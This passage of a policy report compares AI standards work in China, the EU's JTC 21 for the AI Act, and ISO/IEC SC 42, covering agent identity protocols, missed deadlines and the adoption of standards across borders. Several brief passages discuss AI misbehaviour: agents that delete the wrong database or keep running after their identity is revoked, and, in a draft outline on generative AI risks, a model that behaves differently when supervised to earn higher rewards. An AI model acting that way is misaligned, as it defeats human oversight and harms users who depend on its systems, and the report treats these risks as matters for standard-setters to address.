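SAC/SC 42's 2026 programme had three parts: AI in industry, the fit between hardware and software, and international work. Risk management for generative AI came up under international work. SESEC does not report a separate domestic programme for safety.

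### Agents: the interfaces come first

Agent interconnection is the priority that matters most for advanced AI. According to Ma's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, CESI and more than 80 organisations started a joint initiative on agent protocols in July 2025, and 27 organisations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, became the first pilot users that December. In May 2026, the government's joint guidelines on agents called for wider use of the protocols. The Standardization Administration launched GB/Z 185, a seven-part series on agent interconnection, on 26 June.

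The series is meant to let agents from different companies work together. According to MIIT's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"* (2026), foreign protocols such as Anthropic's MCP and Google's A2A have not produced a consensus and do not fully meet the industry's needs. In the Chinese system, a service provider first registers an agent by verifying it, opening an account for it, giving it a unique identity code and issuing credentials. The agent's maker publishes a description of what the agent can do, so that others can find it. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact, and access controls apply when they call outside tools. The provider can later suspend or revoke an agent's identity.

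Some of this is useful for safety. An investigator could trace an action to a registered agent, and revoking a misbehaving agent's identity could cut it off from other agents. But authentication shows only which agent is acting. A registered agent can still delete the wrong database, and it may keep running after its identity code is revoked.

GB/Z documents are only guidance, but experts at the December meeting said that the agent documents could become voluntary national standards or, where warranted, mandatory ones. As of June 2026, the Standardization Administration intends to make the identity code standards mandatory after pilots, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*. It uses the term "agile" for this approach of publishing guidance early, letting companies try it, and then deciding what to strengthen. Standards for auditing agents are to follow, though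 it is unclear whether they will be binding.

In July 2026, organisers in Beijing issued the first 2,000 or so identity codes to AI agents in key industries, according to CCTV News' *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). An English translation of the standards has been published, Russian and Arabic ones are planned, and China wants to promote the system in Southeast Asia.

TC260's mandatory standard on agent security is well behind the interconnection series. The Standardization Administration of China (国家标准委) ordered it the day after the series launched, so companies have about eighteen months to build products around the interfaces before the binding security requirements exist.

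The order matters because a safety rule may depend on a feature of the interface. Suppose one agent hands part of a task to a second, which hands part of that to a third. A person can stop the whole task only if a stop command passes down the chain, and an investigator can find out who authorised it only if a record of the authorisation travels with the task. MIIT's explanation of the series describes neither. If the protocol does not support them, a later standard must either require changes to products already in use or rely on a check that each company performs separately. E-mail had a similar problem because its original protocol did not verify senders, and engineers have spent decades adding partial remedies.

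There is still a reasonable case for standardizing the interfaces first. Pilots can reveal faults that a committee would miss, and guidance is easier to revise than a mandatory standard. An audit rule also needs a way to tell agents apart. The case weakens as adoption grows, and much more once part of the series becomes mandatory. If the identity code becomes mandatory before the end of 2027, Chinese law could require agents to carry a code before it requires them to have an emergency stop.

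### Mandate, position, share and legal force

SAC/SC 42's mandate is well suited to safety work because its scope includes risk management, trustworthiness and governance, as well as technologies, products and applications. Like TC260, it could work on almost any danger of advanced AI that a technical standard can address.

The Trustworthy AI group is in a weaker position than WG9. It can draft standards, but it sits under a subcommittee of TC28, while WG9 answers directly to TC260. It also competes with many more groups for experts and attention.

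No breakdown of the 344 standards by subject is available, but SESEC's December report gives a rough idea of what share concerns safety. It identifies 39 Chinese standards and projects, of which three are mainly about risk or trustworthiness: GB/T 46347, the generative AI proposal and a test method for robots. That is one in thirteen, or somewhat more if identity codes count as safety work. SESEC chose the projects it thought important to European readers, so the share in the full list may well differ.

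This track's documents have much less legal force than TC260's. They are voluntary standards, sector standards and guidance, and the first binding one may be the text on identity codes. The difference is smaller in practice because of purchasing by state-owned enterprises and the habit of turning guidance into standards. ANSI, the American standards institute, has noted recent conversions of GB/Z guidance documents into GB/T voluntary standards.

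### Does the split protect safety work?

The two tracks can be read as a way to protect safety standards from industry. MIIT's officials judge AI policy largely by what it does for manufacturing, and the companies that draft SAC/SC 42's standards have products to sell. A safety project there competes with projects on chips and robots for the committee's time, and an important industry can delay it by objecting. TC260 has a regulator's backing and can get a project for a mandatory standard approved despite objections, as it did with agents.

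The opposite reading is that the split keeps safety out of the standards that engineers build from. TC260 can require an agent to have certain controls, but people elsewhere decide how agents identify themselves, describe their abilities and call tools. On this reading, safety requirements are added late, to a design that others have made. The agent interconnection series fits this reading fairly well, because TC260 opened its consultation on a practice guide for secure agent interaction a month after the interfaces came out.

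Both readings assume more separation than there is. CESI serves both committees, led the work on the interconnection series and is helping to draft the mandatory agent standard. It is also subordinate to MIIT, as the English translation of CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) explains, so the ministry is connected to TC260's work too. The interconnection series also contains security measures, though most are ordinary network access controls.

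CESI's chart of Chinese work assigns trustworthiness and management to TC28, and generative AI security and content labels to TC260. ISO and IEC divide the field in a similar way, with one subcommittee for AI and another, SC 27, for information security. The Chinese split looks like two established committees each extending its existing work to AI, and there is little reason to think anyone designed it with advanced AI in mind.

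For agents, the second reading is currently better supported, because the interfaces are in use and the binding security requirements are not. For mandatory rules in general, the first is better supported, because SAC/SC 42 has produced no such rules. The agent security standard will be a fair test of how much the separation matters. If its drafters find that they need a stop command or an authorisation record that works across companies, CESI can have the interconnection series revised to include it. The separation will have done some harm if they instead leave the interfaces unchanged and ask each company for its own emergency procedure.

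## Europe's committee for the AI Act

In China, most safety rules and most industrial standards come from different committees. Europe has a single AI committee, JTC 21, which works on both safety and industrial standards. The European Commission requests most of the committee's important work.

### Ten subjects

The Commission sent its first standardisation request in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, so JTC 21's experts spent more than a year writing standards for a law whose text could still change. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced this request with one that matched the final Act but kept the same scope.

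The request covers ten subjects. Eight concern AI systems: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two are quality management in the companies that provide the systems, and conformity assessment, which is the procedure for checking that a system or company meets the rules.

The Commission describes harmonised standards in general as "performance-based", but the annex to its request also accepts specifications based on processes or methods. It requires tests and objectively verifiable criteria only "where applicable". Providers choose, declare and measure their own accuracy metrics, although the standards should also define metrics and levels for certain systems where this is justified. JTC 21 could therefore meet much of the request with process requirements. According to *AI Risk Management*, a project summary from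 Germany's standards institute, DIN, the draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what level is acceptable.

The standards must also take account of the "state of the art", which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. This definition is sensible for software that sorts job applications, but many of the relevant tests for advanced AI are still experimental, and a committee that applied the definition strictly might leave them out.

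### Health, safety and fundamental rights

The AI Act extends EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer states what a product is for and must make it safe for that purpose. Legislators added protections for fundamental rights because an AI system can do serious harm without physically injuring anyone, for instance by rejecting job applicants on the basis of their sex.

A high-risk system is one that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC's examples include systems used in critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement. Under the request, the standards bodies must reduce risks from the design and development of these systems "in view of their intended purpose".

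This wording leaves out much of what worries people who work on advanced AI. No developer intends its model to help make a pathogen, and a model that can do so is dangerous even if no one uses it for hiring or policing. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but the Commission had not ordered any standards for them by October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

Under the same request, the standards are meant to help AI spread through the EU's single market as well as to protect the public. CEN and CENELEC must also seek to promote investment, innovation and growth, and consider the costs to smaller companies. JTC 21 had similar aims before the first request arrived. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) justifies standards as a way to encourage widespread adoption of new technologies and help industry develop them.

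These aims are often compatible, since a company that knows exactly what the law requires can sell its product across the EU with less legal risk. They conflict when a strict test would be expensive. The request doesn't say how to resolve such conflicts, so the committee has to find a balance that at least meets the Act's requirements.

### From working draft to Official Journal

Denmark's standards body runs JTC 21's secretariat. The committee has five working groups. WG1 advises on strategy and hosts a forum that looks for gaps and contradictions between the drafts. The other four produce most of the ordered standards.

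| Group | Main ordered work |
|---|---|
| WG2, operational aspects | Risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| WG3, engineering aspects | Datasets and bias |
| WG4, foundational and societal aspects | Logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness |
| WG5, cybersecurity | Protection of AI systems against attack |

A working group circulates a draft, its experts comment, and the editor responds to the comments. An expert who disagrees with a response can ask the group to reconsider it. The risk management draft drew more than 400 such requests, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce for JTC 21.

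The Commission then checks the draft before it goes to public enquiry. It announced in November 2025 that it would do this for every standard it had ordered. The check reduces the risk that JTC 21 will finish a standard that the Commission can't cite. The Commission says such standards were common when it relied on outside consultants. But after it reviewed the cybersecurity draft in 2025, the drafting team had to rewrite much of it.

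Commission officials also attend JTC 21's meetings. By the time the Commission replied to the European Ombudsman's inquiry, seven had registered as observers, five of them from the unit that supervises how companies and authorities apply the Act. They explain the law and point out problems, but they do not vote or draft. In November 2026 the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make sure the standards bodies' work becomes more transparent.

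During the public enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments and vote. A draft needs support from enough national members, and those members must represent enough of the population. The working group then deals with the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a formal vote on the revised text. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. Once a standard passes, all members must adopt it as a national standard without changes.

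After the vote, the Commission makes its final assessment and decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal. Each standard has an Annex Z, which matches the standard's clauses to articles of the AI Act and lists relevant duties that the standard doesn't cover. A company that follows a cited standard may still have to show separately that it meets those duties.

### Missed deadlines

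The first request gave CEN and CENELEC just under two years, until April 2025, to finish standards on all ten subjects. In September 2024 they told the Commission that the work was significantly behind schedule.

In February 2025, two months before the deadline, a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and research centre reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and the structure and scope of individual standards. These problems needed more than light editing, and no standard was finished by the deadline.

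The June 2025 request set a new deadline of 31 August, only ten weeks away. No ordered standard had reached public enquiry by then, so the deadline was unlikely to be met. JTC 21's secretariat seems to have worked to a different date. In a September presentation to EU governments, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), it gave the new deadline as August 2026 and expected the first standards in the second half of that year.

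The secretariat blamed the delay on technically complex standards that were the first of their kind, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard before. The Commission blamed it largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations can be right, because a committee with many members can still lack people who can turn "appropriate accuracy" into something a laboratory could test.

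The original deadline was also very short for a European standard. The average standard takes six years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Less than three and a half years passed between the first AI request and the citation of the first standard, so JTC 21 may not have been slow for a standards committee, even though it was late for the law.

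### The freeze and the shortcuts

On 30 September 2025, the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's committees stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the boards accepted that some of the proposals met market needs, but these would have to wait until the responsible working group had dealt with the enquiry comments on the standards the Commission had requested.

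The freeze focused experts on work the law needed. It presumably also prevented any new standard on advanced AI, since the request concerns only high-risk systems. A member who wanted JTC 21 to start a standard on dangerous model capabilities would have had to wait or persuade the Commission to request one.

At their meeting on 14–16 October, the boards adopted two shortcuts to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A draft that won its enquiry vote could be published without a formal vote. The boards also asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts.

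Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. Critics also objected to the smaller group of drafters. In reply, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* called the measures exceptional and temporary. It said the working groups would still receive each draft for final comments and the public enquiry would remain open to everyone.

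This is a fair defence of the small drafting group, because other experts could still object before the enquiry. It is a weaker defence of skipping the formal vote, because JTC 21 would then address the enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard. Anyone could point out a fault during the enquiry, but JTC 21 would publish the text with the fault in it, and companies could be using that version for years.

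### EN 18286 and the other nine subjects

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first ordered standard to reach public enquiry, which ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. The draft failed to meet both voting thresholds, because too few national members voted for it and those that did represented too small a share of the population. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that it also drew 1,288 comments. If the draft had narrowly passed, JTC 21 could have published it and left all the comments for the next edition.

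The project editor proposed a response to each comment, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to discuss the disputed ones. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and published it that month. On 14 October, almost a year after the enquiry opened, the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert.

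EN 18286 was still the only cited standard a week later, when the European Parliament's researchers updated their timeline. All the others were in development. The table gives the latest known stage for each subject. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Main document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In public enquiry from May 2026 |
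| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Unfinished in July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Unfinished in July 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Both unfinished in July 2026 |
| Accuracy | Formerly part of prEN 18229 | Draft almost ready for the Commission's check in February 2026 |
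| Robustness | Formerly part of prEN 18229 | Same draft as accuracy |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Unfinished in July 2026 |

The European enquiry on risk management was due to end in late July, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. In Germany, however, DIN held a public enquiry on a German and English version from 11 September to 11 November. To finish the main text sooner, WG2 had set aside contributions for a catalogue of AI risks, which it planned to return to in 2026. A checklist of AI risks has since appeared among JTC 21's projects as a Technical Report. If this is the same project, the list of specific risks has moved from a document that could bind companies to a purely informative one.

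The work on accuracy and robustness is harder to follow. In February 2026 a single draft covered both, as the second part of a planned "trustworthiness framework". Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists the main projects as of July. In that list, the framework has three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The accuracy and robustness draft isn't mentioned, though it may have a new number. Any further delay would matter, because these two subjects are best suited to performance requirements.

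For logging, JTC 21 can also draw on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard it is developing with ISO/IEC SC 42. This standard may support at least part of the Act's logging requirement. JTC 21 is also preparing an overview of how all the standards fit together. CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* states that JTC 21's overview will give no presumption of conformity.

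The schedule kept slipping after the shortcuts. In November 2025, JTC 21 adopted a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. The calendar had the first part of the trustworthiness framework, which then covered logging, transparency and human oversight, entering enquiry on 23 January 2026. A narrower draft on logging alone went to enquiry four months after that date. CEN had originally set 12 February 2025 as the due date for that step, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*.

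If the drafts that entered enquiry in May take as long as EN 18286, the Commission will cite them in about May 2027. Drafts that enter enquiry around the end of 2026 would be cited at the end of 2027. Most of the standards will almost certainly miss the boards' target of the last quarter of 2026. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it again.

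### New dates for the high-risk duties

Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying their start to the availability of standards and other support. EU legislators adopted an amendment on 8 July 2026, which was published in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before companies would have had to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity checks, as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

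The duties now start on fixed dates. Rules for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and law enforcement, apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally set. Rules for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally set.

If the duties had been tied to the standards, a company that disliked the rules could have postponed them by prolonging arguments in the committee. Fixed dates remove that incentive to delay, although companies may again face legal duties before they have standards to follow.

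The amendment also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. A component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer meets the definition, so some manufacturers may not need the delayed standards.

### If the standards don't arrive

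One of the Commission's two fallbacks is to issue guidance on how to meet the Act's requirements, which it said it might do to fill gaps left by late standards. Guidance is quicker to write than standards because national standards bodies don't have to vote on it, but companies that follow it gain no presumption of conformity.

Article 41 of the Act provides the stronger fallback. It lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards it ordered are late or inadequate. Companies that follow these rules gain the same presumption of conformity as they would from following a harmonised standard. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications at that stage, but would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment.

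The Commission says it is holding back because the standards process combines technical knowledge with agreement among industry and society. It also has a practical reason. The Commission is confident that its staff can review standards, but writing them is a bigger task that would need many of the experts JTC 21 can't find. Common specifications could still be useful for a strict requirement that the national bodies would never approve, because the Commission wouldn't need their consensus.

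The Commission's October 2026 proposal to speed up the standards system would cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. It would also set clearer deadlines for standards the Commission orders and clearer rules on when it may use common specifications. Companies could use interim documents to help show that they comply. Interim documents might have helped with the AI Act, since several drafts were fairly complete long before they could become standards.

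### Mandate and legal force

JTC 21's mandate is primarily to support EU law, and also to meet "European market and societal needs". Its work on safety therefore depends heavily on what legislators and the Commission ask for. TC260 could begin a standard on loss of control under its existing mandate, with the regulator's support. In principle JTC 21 could too, but the October measures and the freeze show that the standards the Commission has ordered take complete precedence.

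Safety has a strong position in the committee, although no single group is responsible for it. All four drafting groups work on ordered standards, and JTC 21 reports directly to the technical boards. The boards' intervention in 2025 shows how much attention this work gets.

JTC 21 had 35 unfinished projects in July 2026. Eight of those on the Luxembourg list directly support the Commission's request, or nine if the draft on accuracy and robustness is still in progress. That is about a quarter of JTC 21's projects, compared with roughly one in sixteen of TC260's that spring, when TC260's AI safety group had just started. But the European figure includes any project that supports the Act's protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, such as those on logging and conformity assessment. None of the eight is mainly about weapons or loss of control.

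JTC 21's standards have more legal force than China's voluntary standards but less than its mandatory GB standards. Companies may comply with the Act in other ways, but many will probably follow cited standards to gain the presumption of conformity. For now, that presumption covers only the quality management duty, which doesn't apply until December 2027.

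## The international committee and the use countries make of its texts

JTC 21 can adopt texts from ISO/IEC SC 42, the international AI subcommittee, instead of writing every standard itself. Any national standards body can do the same. SC 42 first met in April 2018 and belongs to JTC 1, the committee through which ISO and IEC jointly write information technology standards. SC 42's influence depends on what governments, national institutes and buyers do with its texts.

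### One country, one vote

The members of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 are national standards institutes. The *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists 40 voting members in one place and 45 in another, plus 25 observers. About a third of the members are from developing countries. More than 800 experts take part in the work, but only the national members vote on the results. Each voting member has one vote, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as that of the United States or China.

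ANSI, the American standards institute, runs the secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab, also from the United States, as chair until the end of 2027. The secretariat organises meetings, circulates drafts and runs ballots. The ISO/IEC rulebook requires both the chair and the secretariat to set aside their national point of view. Neither post carries an extra vote, but both bring some influence over the timetable and over whether an objection is judged important enough to prevent consensus.

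American influence over the subcommittee has limits, even though the United States has most of the leading AI developers. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the US delegation at the October 2024 meeting objected to opening ballots on four proposed projects, which concerned removing personal details from training data, the reliability of AI systems, the quality of generative AI's output, and a framework for describing machine learning models. The United Kingdom objected to three of the four, Australia to two and Germany to one. All four are now on the work programme. The resolutions give no reasons for the objections, and a delegation may object because a draft is weak, not because it opposes the subject.

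Another 26 organisations have the closest form of liaison, which lets them comment and send experts but not vote. They include the European Commission, the OECD, the World Trade Organization and Consumers International. Neither the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, nor any government AI safety institute is among them, though their staff can join through a national delegation.

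### Trustworthiness and functional safety

ISO/IEC SC 42 has five working groups, on foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, applications and computing methods. Chinese experts sit in all five, according to 央广网. The committee also has joint groups with other committees on subjects such as testing, health and natural language.

The trustworthiness group, WG 3, does most of the safety work and has an Irish convenor until the end of 2027. "Trustworthiness" is a broad term, and the group's projects include the reliability of AI systems, a template for documenting ethical issues, and the risks of generative AI. Like China's WG9, it can draft standards, but it sits one level lower because it belongs to a subcommittee, while WG9 belongs to a full committee.

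The committee works on functional safety through JWG 4, a joint group with the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508, the main international standard in that field. The work began inside WG 3 in April 2020. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the original project covered three situations. In the first, AI performs part of a safety function, for example when a camera system recognises a hand and stops a press. In the second, a conventional safety function guards equipment that AI controls, such as a fixed speed limiter on a self-driving forklift. In the third, engineers use AI to design the safety function.

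That project led to a purely informative Technical Report. JWG 4 is now writing a three-part Technical Specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with requirements in the first part, guidance in the second and examples in the third. By June 2026 the committee had finished commenting on drafts of all three. The group is also responsible for a project on measuring the uncertainty of an AI system's outputs.

JWG 4 may well be the group best placed to write performance requirements, because functional safety engineers are used to setting limits on how often a protective function may fail. Their method works when they can identify the dangerous event in advance and put the machine into a safe state. A press is safe once it stops, but stopping a chatbot does little good after it has explained how to grow a pathogen. An AI agent is somewhere in between, because an operator can stop it but may not be able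 to undo what it has already done.

Some of the most relevant work on advanced AI is in neither group. A joint group on testing has a series, ISO/IEC 42119, whose planned seventh part covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it can fail. In 2024 the business plan described this idea as exploratory testing of large language models. By June 2026 it was an approved project but was still being drafted.

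### What is in the catalogue

In June 2026, ISO listed 43 published documents and 49 projects in development under ISO/IEC SC 42. The table groups them by kind, based on their titles. Projects on measuring performance and quality have their own row because they fit none of the other kinds.

| Kind of work | Published | In development | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | 10 | 16 | Concepts and terminology |
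| Data | 13 | 5 | Data quality for machine learning |
| Management | 5 | 4 | ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems |
| Performance and quality | 4 | 7 | Measuring how well AI classifies things |
| Safety and trustworthiness | 11 | 16 | Functional safety |
| Interface | 0 | 1 | A framework for describing models |

Someone else might easily put five or six of these documents in different rows. For example, a standard on the life cycle of AI systems counts here as management, and one on the reliability of AI systems counts as safety.

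About a third of the projects in development concern safety and trustworthiness, a larger share than at TC260, SAC/SC 42 or JTC 21. This figure uses a broad definition that includes bias in healthcare, ethical documentation and the use of AI to nudge people's behaviour. A narrower count of projects close to the dangers of advanced AI would include four of the 49, or about one in twelve. These four cover generative AI risks, red teaming, human oversight and incident reports. Eleven of the sixteen projects that meet the broad definition are Technical Specifications, not full standards.

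The interface row is nearly empty, and no title in the catalogue mentions agents, although China has already published its agent interconnection series. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025) gives a reason such work often happens outside ISO and IEC. Hundreds of industry consortia compete for new IT standards, many people think consortia are quicker and easier to work in, and most consortia give their documents away.

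The subcommittee's mandate is to lead JTC 1's AI standards programme and guide other committees that work on applications of AI. The mandate doesn't mention safety. At the first meeting, in Beijing, the members added societal concerns to the subcommittee's programme. According to the business plan, the aim is to speed up the adoption of technology while making sure that adoption is responsible. JTC 1 gives five reasons for IT standards, beginning with products that work together, then global supply chains and trade, with safe use included in the last.

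AI safety is also not among the main outcomes listed for JTC 1's May 2026 meeting, which include coordination on the metaverse, computers modelled on the brain, and software that uses fewer resources (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). This is weak evidence of neglect, because JTC 1 leaves AI to its subcommittee.

On legal force, ISO/IEC SC 42 ranks below the Chinese and European committees, because its standards have no legal effect until somebody else acts.

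### ITU, IEEE and the Seoul summit

ITU and IEEE also write international AI standards, but their memberships differ. ITU's members are states, though companies can join its technical work. It has been working with ISO and IEC on standards for detecting deepfakes and showing where images and video come from. IEEE works through individual engineers and companies rather than national delegations, so a few committed specialists can start a project that forty countries would not. IEEE 7001 defines testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, and IEEE 7009 covers designing such systems to fail safely. Both are voluntary, and a country is less likely to base a law on a text that no national delegation voted for.

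ISO, IEC and ITU held an International AI Standards Summit in Seoul in December 2025 and issued a joint statement. They promised to consider the social as well as the technical side of AI, look more closely at how standards affect human rights, involve a wider range of people, and help countries build expertise. These commitments concern how committees work and set no limit or test that a model must meet.

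### How a text crosses borders

The Vienna Agreement of 1991 lets ISO and CEN develop a standard together. One side's committee leads the drafting, and the members of both organizations vote on the text in parallel. If both approve it, it becomes both an international and a European standard, and CEN's members must withdraw any conflicting national one. The Frankfurt Agreement provides for similar cooperation between IEC and CENELEC.

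The two AI committees have found the arrangement hard to use. ISO/IEC SC 42 set up a group in 2022 to consider which JTC 21 projects the two committees could develop jointly. The subcommittee's business plan listed how the two agreements apply among the challenges of 2023, and in October 2024 it asked the group whether to change how it worked or disband. One likely cause is that a harmonised standard has to follow the AI Act closely, and Japan or Brazil has little reason to vote for clauses built around an EU law. Joint work is still possible on narrower subjects such as logging, where the standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage by June 2026.

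A country can also, on its own, adopt a finished text. An identical adoption changes nothing of substance. A modified adoption contains technical changes, which the national body must mark and explain. If the changes go further or remain unexplained, the national standard isn't an adoption, even if its drafters copied whole clauses. Companies can assume that work done for one standard will satisfy the other only if the adoption is identical.

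European countries are adopting the international vocabulary of AI. A European enquiry on an amendment about generative AI to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* closed in November 2025, and publication is planned for March 2027.

In November 2026, according to Xinhua's website, Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of CESI, said that EU bodies had taken up ISO/IEC 5259-4 as an important technical reference for assessing compliance. China led the drafting of the standard, which covers data quality. Fan didn't name the bodies. Using a standard as a reference in this way creates no presumption of conformity, and JTC 21 is writing its own standard on datasets for the AI Act.

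Trade law adds some pressure to use international texts. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards, unless those standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate means of reaching a legitimate aim. A regulation that protects health, safety or national security and follows an international standard is presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily, so a complaining country must show that it does.

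Peru used the rule to win a case against the EU in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a single European species, but an international food standard allowed names such as "Peruvian sardines" for the species Peru exported. An AI developer's government could try a similar argument against a regional safety test. But the agreement covers goods, so it is uncertain how far it applies to a model that customers use over the internet. It also gives governments no reason to start regulating.

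### What Europe and China did with the texts

ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate for use under the AI Act, because Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. If the European Commission had accepted it, companies could have used a standard published in 2023. The Commission rejected it because of its notion of risk and because its management system has a different aim from the Act's.

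ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, on an organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose a bank's AI system turns down some people who could repay a loan. Under ISO's definition, the bank might weigh lost customers and possible lawsuits against the money it saves on staff. Under the Act's definition, it has to start from the harm to the people it rejected, which the savings don't reduce.

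The practical difference is somewhat smaller than the definitions suggest, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess the effects of their AI on individuals and society. The difference in purpose is harder to reconcile. An organisation can use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage its AI work according to its own policies, whereas Article 17 requires a system that ensures products comply with the law. JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286. A company that sells in Europe and elsewhere may end up with two overlapping management systems, or one system with two sets of audit documents.

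The Commission's decision wasn't a general rejection of international texts. In February 2024 the European bodies published an unchanged version of ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024). Adopting it had little consequence for them, because the document is guidance and supports no legal duty.

China used the same guidance differently. GB/T 46347, the national standard from the Trustworthy AI group, takes its description of the risk management process from ISO/IEC 23894, but it is neither an identical nor a modified adoption. SESEC reports that the drafters added their own assessment model, with graded levels of risk, a list of risk elements and requirements for an organisation's capabilities. The standard also gives a method for calculating an AI product's risk level.

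A company can use the international guidance to organise its own work without being graded. The Chinese standard lets a customer or an outside assessor place the company or its product on a scale. That makes the Chinese text easier to check, though a grade is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 23894 has done some of the work towards a Chinese grade but still has to be assessed. Even a good grade does not count as proof for a European regulator.

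The third case is still in progress. In October 2024 ISO/IEC SC 42 proposed a project on the risks of generative AI, now called ISO/IEC TS 25568, with Qing An of Alibaba as project leader. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024) gives three reasons for the project. ISO/IEC 23894 doesn't cover the sources of risk specific to generative AI, ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls for them, and no ISO standard specifies who in the supply chain should deal with which risk. The first danger the proposal lists is that AI could help untrained people cause harm with knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with malicious software.

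The outline ISO circulated with the proposal was unusually close to the concerns of people who work on advanced AI. Its eight objectives include avoiding catastrophic threats and "uncontrollable model autonomy". One example is a model that learns to earn higher rewards by behaving differently when humans supervise it, a problem that few drafts in any of the committees describe so directly.

The same outline shows how hard it is to turn such worries into requirements. Under "catastrophic threat" it groups weapons knowledge with obscene content and emotional attachment to chatbots. Developers mostly have to "fully consider" these things, a requirement that is hard to fail. The outline also requires generated content to align with "mainstream social values", a phrase that fits Chinese content rules better than the law of most other members. The clauses on treating and controlling risks were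 still blank.

The outline makes the provider and regulators responsible for malicious use of a running system, not the developer of the underlying model. One argument for this is that the provider can see and block users. But a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and may be the only one able to do so if anyone can download the model. Alibaba develops models, so it has an interest in who is held responsible.

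The text may have changed a good deal from the outline after two years of comments. ISO/IEC dates the start of the committee draft stage to 8 May 2026. In November, Chinese officials presented the project as the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. In Xinhua's account, they said it was a response to deepfakes and poisoned models, and they did not mention weapons or autonomy.

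The drafters from Alibaba Cloud are using the international document's framework for their proposed Chinese national standard, but one of them told colleagues in December 2025 that the international document's technical content was unlikely to be directly usable in China. SESEC expects the changes to be too large for even a modified adoption, which would leave China with a national standard that differs from the international text it is leading the work on.

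This apparent inconsistency may arise because the two texts serve different purposes. The domestic one has to work with Chinese rules on content, while the international one needs votes from countries that don't share those rules. The Commission made much the same judgement when it refused ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17. Leading the international project still benefits China, because its experts choose the structure from which other countries start. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) describes such work as turning the country's industrial practices into global public goods.

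### One standard or several

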